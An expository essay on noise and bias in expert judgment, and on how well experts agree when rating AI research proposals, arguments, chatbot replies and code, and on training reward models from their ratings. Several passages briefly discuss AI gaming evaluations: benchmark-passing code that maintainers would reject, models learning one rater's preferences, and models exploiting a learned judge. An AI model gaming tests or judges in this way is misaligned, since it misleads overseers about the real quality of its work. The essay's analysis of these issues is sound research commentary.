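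*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) cites several controlled experiments in which communication improved numerical estimates, although theorists have usually expected crowds to be most accurate when their members are independent. In one of the largest experiments, published by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in 2018, more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's original estimates. According to Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, none of the averaging rules the researchers tried on the individual estimates did as well as the groups.

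Averaging 5,000 independent estimates removes nearly all the noise, so most of the remaining error must have been bias in the crowd as a whole. The groups had therefore reduced bias, which averaging could not do.

The benefit of discussion may not carry over to tasks with weak ground truth. Someone who estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower by comparing it with a building she knows can explain her reasoning to the group, but an argument that a grant is important gives colleagues less to check. At NeurIPS and in the mock NIH panels, discussion within panels did little or nothing to bring the judgments of separate panels closer together.

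### Criteria and comparisons

Another remedy is to score separate qualities before giving an overall verdict, so that one strong impression does not colour everything else. In the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewers ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before going on to the next. By his own account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. An intuitive overall score did equally well, provided the interviewer gave it last.

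Combining the scores with a fixed formula also removes the pattern noise that arises when judges weight the same qualities differently. A list of criteria is not enough by itself to make scores reliable. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) studied a Norwegian health programme whose reviewers scored 13 criteria and also gave an overall score. The overall scores imply a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.14 in 2017 and 0.20 in 2018. A shared list can also bias all reviewers in the same way, because they may all overlook a quality that the funder left out.

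*Pairwise comparison* asks only which of two items is better. A common way to turn the choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength *s* and assumes that A beats B with probability

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. Comparing two items removes level noise completely, because a strict judge is equally strict with both. It also removes the effect of any passing mood that applies to both. On H1 Connect, removing differences in strictness would raise the papers' share of the variance from 18% to about 24% (18/74). The gain would be much smaller at the Norwegian funders.

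Pattern noise remains even when experts compare proposals in pairs. The designers who chose between pairs of AI-generated screens agreed only 62.4% of the time. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of work, since 100 proposals make 4,950 pairs. A well-chosen sample is usually enough, though.

### Training and feedback for reviewers

Reviewers may differ because they read the scale differently. On the NIH's scale from 1 to 9, a 5 means a good proposal, but professors are used to marking work around 50% as a fail. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, made an 11-minute video explaining what each score means, and randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch it or not. The professors then matched scores to four short descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness. Those who watched the video were right 74% of the time, compared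 with 35% for the others, and their agreement (ICC) was 0.89 instead of 0.61. Experienced reviewers gained as much as novices.

The reviewers in this experiment rated four descriptions rather than proposals, and Sattler and colleagues took those descriptions word for word from the NIH scoring guide that the video had just explained. The result shows that many reviewers did not know the scale and that a video can teach it. It does not show that two reviewers will agree on whether a real weakness is moderate or major, which is probably where most pattern noise comes from. The reliability estimates are also very uncertain because there were only four descriptions. The confidence intervals run from 0.71 to 0.99 with the video and from 0.32 to 0.96 without it.

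Hesselberg and colleagues tested feedback to reviewers of real proposals in 2018. They randomly assigned 42 reviewers to receive either general information about the committee's scores or individual reports comparing their own scores with the committee's. The individual reports came once before the review period and again while reviewers could still change their scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average difference between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points in the group with individual reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the group with general information. The two improvements did not differ statistically significantly.

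The trial had no group without feedback, so the improvement in both groups may have come from the feedback, an extra year's experience or a different set of proposals. It also had so few reviewers that it could have missed a modest benefit. But reports of this kind can mainly correct level noise, because a reviewer learns from them that she is stricter than her colleagues, not who is right. They therefore don't provide the feedback that Kahneman and Klein have in mind. If the committee overrates fashionable topics, a reviewer who doesn't will learn only that her scores differ from her colleagues' scores.

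### Replacing a judge with a model of her judgments

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, each of the 861 patients had 11 test scores and an independent diagnosis. Goldberg used regression to find the weights that best reproduced each clinician's judgments, then applied those weights to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. In a large 2008 meta-analysis, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth found that this *bootstrapping effect* was general and that the judges' inconsistency was crucial to explaining it.

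A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same scores, so it has no occasion noise. Psychologists describe the gain with the *lens model equation*:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy here means correlation with the outcome. Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and Rₛ measures how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's verdicts. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the verdicts that the formulas leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge's departures from her usual formula tend to be right. The model of the judge, which is the formula fitted to her verdicts, has an accuracy of G × Rₑ.

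Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8. The model's accuracy is 0.54. If the judge's departures from the model are pure noise (C = 0), her accuracy is 0.43. She would outperform the model only if C were above about 0.23, which could happen if, for example, she notices important facts that aren't included in the test scores.

The result could have occurred even if the clinicians had not found the right weights. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even formulas with random weights tended to outperform judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Most of the benefit can therefore come from knowing which cues matter and applying them consistently.

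The method also requires cues that can be expressed as numbers. The 11 test scores already are, but an editor may judge a novel's prose well without being able to measure it. A model of one judge also reproduces her strictness and stable preferences, so in the invented example it would remove only a third of the noise. Averaging models of several judges would remove more, but the average would still contain any bias the judges shared.

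### Scoring judges without an answer key

A funder might prefer to find its best reviewers and give their scores more weight. Without outcomes, it cannot check who is right, but it can look for signs of expertise in the scores themselves. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, which rewards judges for telling different items apart and for treating the same item consistently:

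CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) measure discrimination as the mean square between items and inconsistency as the mean square between repeated scores for the same item. For Reviewer 1 in the example, these are 16 and 2, so her CWS, the ratio of the two, is 8. Reviewer 2 gave both proposals the same average score, so her CWS is 0. That 0 would be fair if the trial were the better proposal, but unfair if the two were equally good.

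Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers. Its ranking of 20 students doing mental arithmetic correlated at 0.46 with their ranking by accuracy. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68. Ranking the golfers by closeness to the group's average did better, at 0.89, but they were all aiming at a target they could see.

The index does not measure whether a judge is consistent about the right thing. Suppose a third reviewer ignores the science and scores proposals by the fame of the applicant's university. She gives the trial 9 and then 8, and the survey 2 and then 3. Her mean squares are 36 and 0.5, so her CWS is 72, nine times Reviewer 1's.

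The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, compares judges with one another. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The main part of the score is

log(actual share giving the answer / share that the group predicted)

where the group's prediction is the geometric mean of its members' predictions. A smaller part rewards accurate predictions. The method rewards answers that are *surprisingly common*. People who hold an opinion usually think it more common than other people do, so each person should expect her honest opinion to be more common than the group predicts. That gives her a reason to report it truthfully.

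*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses a related rule to choose a group's answer. It picks the answer that is more common than the group predicted. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, so more people answer Harrisburg than the group predicted. The rule can therefore correct a majority's mistake if a minority knows better and expects to be outnumbered. In tests that included dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, according to MIT News.

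The Bayesian truth serum can reward a mistaken majority when the minority doesn't expect most others to make the mistake. Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers approve a flawed plan because it is well written, and 30 reject it. Those who approve it predict 60% approval, and those who reject it predict 50%. The group's average prediction is about 57%, so approval is more common than predicted. On the main part of the score, each reviewer who missed the flaw gets about +0.21, and each one who caught it gets −0.35. If those who approved had predicted 80% approval and those who rejected had predicted 90%, rejection would have been the answer that was more common than predicted.

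### Errors that the whole panel shares

Averaging, pairwise comparison, training judges to use the rating scale, and models of judges do not correct a bias that the judges share. Discussion and Prelec's rule can correct it, but only if someone on the panel already knows what the others don't. Reliable feedback on outcomes could also correct it, but these fields mostly lack such feedback.

A funder can still reduce some bias by changing who sits on the panel. Arbuzov separates the bias that every judge holds from the bias that members of one panel share because, for instance, they trained in the same way. Choosing different judges from the same profession can't remove the first kind, but choosing people with different training reduces the second. If it lowered the correlation between twelve judges' biases from 0.9 to 0.3, the panel would reduce bias as much as 2.8 independent judges would,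 instead of 1.1. The panel's ICC would probably fall, though, because its members would disagree more.

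## How well experts agree about AI output

Researchers have measured how much experts agree about AI output in the same way as for papers and grants. Agreement ranges from no better than chance to far higher than among journal referees. It depends largely on what the experts judged and on whether the researchers counted all the experts' judgments or only the most confident ones.

### Research proposals

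For the TASTE study, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that human researchers had written for an Anthropic fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked out what questions might have led to them and wrote up to 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of selection, mostly by the model itself, 135 AI-written proposals of 200 to 250 words remained, three for each of 45 questions.

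Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored these proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals and privately gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated how confident they were in their judgment of each set. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it.

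Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had taken no part in the conversation:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

The often-quoted rise from 53% to 68% compares all judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Across all judgments, agreement fell slightly, to about what coin tosses would give. As at NeurIPS and in the mock NIH panels, discussion within groups did not bring separate groups closer together. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% is based on only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 57% to 79%, so the increase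 could easily be chance.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues wanted pairs of proposals with a clear winner. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also allowed pairs that answered different questions, which gave them many more candidates. If the ten researchers shared the work equally, each scored 54 proposals, which gives about 14,000 chances for a pair to qualify. Only 166 pairs passed. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

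Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in 77% of these pairs of proposals. This figure covers 85 pairs and excludes seven ties. Often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals, so the comparison used a different person's score for each. Where the same person had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement, but on only 50 pairs. Dropping different pairs to meet the limit of ten would have moved the 77% to anywhere between 70% and 82%.

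One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences that count as correct answers in TASTE. A model could therefore raise its score substantially by learning that person's preferences, although other researchers' scores support most of the answers.

Filtering makes sense for a test, because a question that splits experts evenly can't be used to measure whether a model has good judgment. But someone overseeing AI research would have to judge whatever proposals came in, including the thousands of comparisons the filter removed. For that job, 49% to 53% is a better estimate of how much two researchers would agree.

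Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
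| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time, a literature search, clearer writing and better instructions might prevent the 37% of disagreements that come from misreading, missing knowledge, confusing text and uncertainty about the question. Experiments could settle many of the factual disputes, but not disagreements about how much weight to give different considerations.

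The AI models did worse than the researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Most of the others were close to chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, were told to judge the proposals on their ideas. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. Some of the gap between models and researchers therefore comes from the models' preference for more direct answers.

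A model could also score higher than 77%, because that figure is the agreement between two sets of human judgments, and both contain errors. If the two sets were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would pick the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score about 87%.

### Arguments

Experts agree much more about the quality of individual arguments. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments. The current version has 560 short texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. Raters use a detailed rubric to score each argument from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct. They then give an overall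 score.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This critique fails because reporting someone's moral belief is not making a moral claim, and three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true is itself partly a moral claim. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

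Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that a model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would reach only about 0.85, because the human ratings are noisy. If that ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability, the reliability is about 0.72, at least twice that of a typical journal referee. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters this reliable would agree on which of two arguments is better about 76% of the time.

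However, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so at most 695 of the 2,140 ratings come from anyone else. LMCA is therefore largely a record of one careful person's judgment, though colleagues have checked a sample of it. A model that learned to match these ratings would also learn any blind spots she has.

Experts agree more about arguments partly because most of what they need is on the page. In an earlier test with 52 critiques, Cooper and colleagues found that raters could agree on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. But assessing a research proposal means predicting what an experiment will find and deciding how much the answer matters, and differences over these two judgments accounted for 44% of the recorded disagreements in TASTE. Peer review has a similar divide between checking a paper's methods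 and judging its importance.

Such disputes also arise over arguments. After seven to eight hours of discussion, the raters still disagreed widely on three of the 52 critiques. They interpreted one critique differently. In another, they disagreed about how compelling an intuition was, and in the third, about whether the original text had already allowed for the objection.

The design of the two studies probably explains some of the difference too. LMCA includes many weak critiques by AI models and many strong ones by the researchers themselves, and a wide range of quality raises a correlation. The TASTE proposals had passed several rounds of selection, and 72% of their scores were a 2 or a 3. Cooper's fellow raters also worked on the same project and spent about nine minutes discussing each critique in the test, more than twice as long as the TASTE researchers had for each proposal.

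A fairer comparison would give both tasks to the same people. The TASTE researchers could rate both whole proposals and specific criticisms of them, such as the claim that a control condition is inadequate. If they agreed much more about the criticisms, the difference would come from the task, not from the raters or the range of quality.

### Rubrics for mental health chatbots

Two studies of mental health chatbots, both from 2026, reached very different levels of agreement although both gave clinicians a rubric.

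In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as self-harm and psychosis. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.27 for all the ratings pooled, and averaged 0.21 for the separate qualities, ranging from 0.09 to 0.30. The pooled figure is probably higher because it also counts differences between qualities, such as generally higher marks for relevance than for boundaries.

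Agreement, measured by ICC, was lowest for boundaries, meaning whether the reply made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 and reserved high marks for those that reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Another thought a reply was fine if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8, respectively.

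Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. A negative alpha can mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it, but it can also result from a large gap between a strict rater and a lenient one who rank the replies in the same order. The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether a reply needed a reminder, though they could easily have agreed on whether it contained one. An average of their scores would represent neither view.

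The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do the most damage. Their scores for these replies were about 0.60 points from the average, compared with 0.46 points for replies about ADHD, which is a modest difference.

The harm ratings are hard to interpret because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treat a high harm score as a sign of more harm. One psychiatrist's scores for the severity and likelihood of harm averaged 4.7 and 4.8, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist found the replies the safest or the most dangerous. Either way, scores so close to the top of the scale leave little variation between replies, which lowers the ICC.

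Clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, agreed much more when they used VERA-MH, the company's test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six of the company's clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and AI-simulated users, with three clinicians rating each. They rated five aspects of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help, as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. Alpha for their ratings was 0.77.

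The raters filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of weighing up an overall impression, and the most serious fault determined the rating. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a later form of the rubric as a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, and report that this structure made clinicians' ratings more consistent.

In an earlier trial, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians with little training used a vaguer version of the rubric. Any two of them gave different ratings 57% of the time, barely better than the 60% or so expected by chance, given how often they used each category. In the later study, any two clinicians disagreed on only 17% of ratings on average. (Bentley and colleagues report 25%, which is how often at least one of the three clinicians differed from the others.) The company had also changed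 the training, the raters and the conversations, so the improvement can't all be credited to the rubric.

Neither study shows that the clinicians using VERA-MH were more accurate. The rubric left them less to judge, because it counts a chatbot that never mentions being an AI as suboptimal, and so they did not have to decide the question that divided Jafari's psychiatrists. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that no universal guidelines exist for how chatbots should respond to suicide risk, so the company wrote its own rules from research, clinical guidelines and outside advice. Trained clinicians can apply those rules consistently, as the alpha of 0.77 shows. Finding out whether chatbots that follow the rules keep more people safe would require data on real users.

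The study also compared the clinicians' ratings of suicide risk with the level the researchers had assigned to each simulated user in advance. The two matched 72% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician rated the risk lower than the assigned level. The AI playing the user may have failed to convey the danger, or the clinicians may share a tendency to underestimate it, a bias that alpha could not detect.

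When one clinician rated a chatbot's behaviour as potentially very harmful, another rated the same behaviour as best practice about one time in ten. The scoring rule probably contributes to these disagreements, because missing a single serious fault can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

High agreement can also result from how people develop a rubric. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts apply written standards to AI answers about the news. They reported an alpha of 0.72 for neutrality and 0.69 to 0.83 for the quality of sources. When experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the team revises it. This removes ambiguous wording, but it can also remove a question that experts were right to find difficult.

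### Rating ideas before and after the work

Low agreement would matter less if expert ratings still predicted which ideas work. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto began to test this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had 49 natural language processing researchers write research ideas and an AI system generate ideas on the same topics. A group of 79 researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

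Individual reviewers were unreliable. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, reanalysed 228 ratings of 98 of the ideas. When they split each idea's ratings into two halves, the novelty scores correlated at 0.26, which implies a reliability of 0.42 for the average of all an idea's ratings. Ideas had 2.3 ratings on average, so a single rating had a reliability of about 0.23, similar to that of a referee's report or a grant review. The AI ideas' lead in novelty could still be real, because it is an average over many ratings.

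In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a human or an AI idea from the first study to carry out. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whose idea it was. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

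The first reviewers had apparently overrated the AI ideas as a group, so adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake. But the follow-up only partially tests predictive validity, because its outcome is another set of expert ratings. The later reviewers had much more to check because they could see experimental results, but they could also have been biased. With only 43 projects, differences in how well the researchers carried out the ideas also matter.

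In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers were more doubtful about AI ideas from the start. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers that researchers had published in 2026, without being told which were which. Each document received two reviews. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored about 4 points lower on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success, so reviewers who judged ideas by the quality of the writing would have missed most of the gap in expected success.

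Reviewers labelled the document as AI-generated in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers, so some of the lower scores could reflect prejudice against work that looked AI-generated. The comparison also favours the human papers, because their authors had chosen to pursue and publish those ideas, while nobody had tried the AI proposals.

The main part of *IdeaTaste* measures how closely AI proposals resemble the work researchers went on to publish. Reviewers rated the expected success of proposals that resembled a 2026 paper at 54 points, and of those that resembled none at 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities. But reviewers may simply have more faith in approaches they have seen others use.

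Resemblance to published work is a poor substitute for expert judgment. Of the six models tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5, against 49.5 for the human papers. Carrying out a random sample of the proposals would show whether the reviewers' ratings or resemblance was the better guide.

Three experts agreed more closely in *InsightPro* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas in 12 fields. Their scores for 72 ideas correlated at 0.57 on average across six qualities. The ideas came from six AI systems and kept their original formats, so the experts may have agreed partly because some systems had better ideas, or because they reacted similarly to how each system presents its ideas. They agreed least about soundness, which is probably the quality most relevant to whether an idea would work.

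### Office work, medicine, fiction and code

Agreement is also limited in ordinary professional work. For GDPval, a 2025 test from OpenAI, experienced professionals in 44 occupations compared AI and human versions of documents such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Two professionals agreed about 71% of the time, more than the 62% for designers comparing AI-generated screens, possibly because briefs have to meet clearer requirements.

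HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, breaks the task into smaller parts. Physicians wrote specific criteria for replies to 5,000 health conversations and judged whether replies met some of the criteria. They agreed only about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion. Narrow questions are therefore not enough to produce the agreement seen in VERA-MH. Training and precise definitions probably matter too, since a physician still has to decide, for example, how much context is enough.

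Experts on fiction agreed moderately well in *Art or Artifice?* (2023). Tuhin Chakrabarty and his colleagues had ten creative writing experts apply 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the characters are complex, to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by AI models. Kappa was 0.41 for individual tests, and the number of tests a story passed correlated at 0.69 between experts. The magazine's stories passed about 85% of the tests and the AI stories between 9% and 30%, so the stories varied unusually widely in quality. Better AI writing would narrow that range and probably make agreement harder.

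Expert judgment of computer code can be compared with automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a widely used coding benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The tests check only the behavior they were written to cover, while maintainers also look for code that would be hard to maintain or that breaks something else.

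The maintainers were inconsistent too, approving only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR allowed for this when it estimated that half of the AI changes would fail. Some of the remaining objections may be matters of taste, but others concern faults that a new test could detect. Maintainers who record their reasons could turn those objections into tests and keep their judgment for faults that nobody knows how to test.

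## Training AI on expert judgments

Without special training, language models are poor at rejecting weak research plans. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals extracted from conference papers that reviewers had scored clearly high or clearly low for soundness. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the high-scoring proposals and 74.0% of the low-scoring ones. When instructed to reject by default, they approved 36.2% and 19.9%. The gap was 18 points before and 16 after, so the stricter instructions made the models approve fewer proposals overall but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The reviewers had seen the full papers, including flaws that may not show in a proposal. But the models also approved 64.8% of the plans that other researchers had judged unsound from the proposal alone. Training on experts' verdicts is meant to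 teach models the standards that instructions fail to convey.

### From ratings to a reward model

The usual method has three steps:

1. Experts compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which reads an output and gives it a number that predicts the experts' opinion.
3. Developers use the numbers to improve another model's output. They can have it write 16 drafts and keep the one with the highest reward. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-reward drafts.

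The Bradley-Terry model links the experts' choices to the rewards. If outputs A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that an expert prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

where *r* is the logarithm of the strength *s* that ranks proposals in pairwise comparison. With rewards of 2 and 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the expert did choose A, training moves the two rewards slightly further apart. If she chose B, it makes a larger change in the other direction. The reward model calculates *r* from the text, so after thousands of such adjustments it can score outputs that no expert has seen.

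### Noise and bias in the training data

Experts' independent mistakes mainly increase the amount of data needed. If each expert picks the better of two plans 80% of the time, a majority vote of seven experts is right about 97% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, it takes about 65 experts to reach 95%. A reward model doesn't need all those votes on the same pair, because it can learn the same pattern from single votes on many similar pairs.

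Noise also shrinks the differences between rewards but doesn't change their order. If 90% of experts prefer A, A's reward is 2.2 higher than the alternative's. If random slips reverse a fifth of the choices, 74% of them favour A and its reward is still 1.0 higher.

A shared bias doesn't average out in this way. Suppose experts choose the more ambitiously framed of two equally good plans 70% of the time. The reward model learns to add 0.85 to a plan's score for ambitious framing, because that best predicts their choices. A hundred times as much data would only make that estimate more precise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up annotators' biases and superficial features such as length and formatting.

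### A judge of philosophical arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes a model trained on LMCA, the dataset of rated arguments in which one researcher supplied most of the ratings. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without written reasoning. They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Training on written reasoning would have required experts to write out their thinking for every critique, which is much more work than giving a rating.

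Training moved the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the model was penalised less for ratings near the expert's than for distant ones. If training had only matched the model's average rating to the expert's, the model could have produced a middling rating by splitting its probability between the two extremes.

The researchers measured how often, and how badly, the judge misordered critiques of the same text. Training reduced this ranking error on unseen critiques in all five ways of dividing the data, and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In one division, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the training data. A run of twelve passes reached 0.0532 with 262 training critiques instead of 343. They tried the longer run on only that division, but it suggests that training can reduce the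 error further than their main results show.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert considered very weak. These are the results for critiques she rated at 0.1 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Author of critique | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Untrained model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained model rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
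| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. But LMCA used AI judges to filter the AI-written critiques, so the weak critiques that remained were probably the kind that AI judges overrate.

The researchers reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin to check whether the trained judge had just learned to distrust a style. The judge kept its advantage over the untrained model on the reworded critiques, but in Mandarin it did worse in two of the five divisions. The twelve-pass version cut the Mandarin error from 0.0980 to 0.0547. Memorised wording therefore can't explain the gain, but the judge could still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as types of objection that AI models often raise and this expert usually dislikes.

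Nobody has yet trained a model to write arguments that the judge rates highly, and the researchers expect such a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It is also unclear how well the judge would match other experts, because one person supplied the training ratings and nearly all the test ratings.

### Learning from where papers appeared

Journals' past decisions record far more expert judgments than any team could collect by asking experts directly. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige. An AI model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results and the names of the authors and journal. Gong and colleagues then trained language models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch.

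In management, they trained on 4,479 pitches and tested on 120 others, 30 from each tier. They also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, as well as 174 junior researchers, to rate the test pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| One editor or board member, average | 36.2% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
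| Majority of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The majority figures exclude ties, and the editors and board members tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. Their agreement was barely above chance by kappa (0.047). Krippendorff's alpha, which here gives partial credit when raters choose neighbouring tiers, was 0.307, about the same as for journal referees.

Gong and colleagues think that individual editors' decisions are noisy, but that thousands of them together reflect a consistent standard, which the models learn in training even though no editor can fully state it. But the models may have learned which topics and styles the journals in each tier favour rather than which ideas are good.

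A bigger panel of editors might not do better, because noise doesn't seem to be their main problem. Despite the panel's size, each pitch had only about three ratings from editors and board members. But it had about 21 from junior researchers, enough to remove much of the noise, and their majority did no better. The raters were also answering a different question from the models. They were asked how good the idea was, while the models were trained on where similar articles had appeared.

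Some of the models' advantage probably comes from learning the boundaries between tiers. When Gong and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two pitches at a time, it picked the one from the higher tier in 76.0% of 300 pairs before training and 84.3% after. It could therefore rank pitches fairly well before training, even though untrained models did little better than guessing at naming a pitch's tier. The editors may also have had trouble with the boundaries, but they did not compare pairs, so this is untested.

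A model can also infer the tier from the topic alone. In economics, the second-lowest tier has seven journals, including ones on health economics, population economics and economic history. When the best model assigned a pitch to that tier, it was right 97.4% of the time. Yet it recognised only 46% of the pitches from the five most prestigious journals, which publish on every part of economics. In psychology, where accuracy reached 85.5%, one of the four journals in the second tier specialises in environmental psychology and another in research methods.

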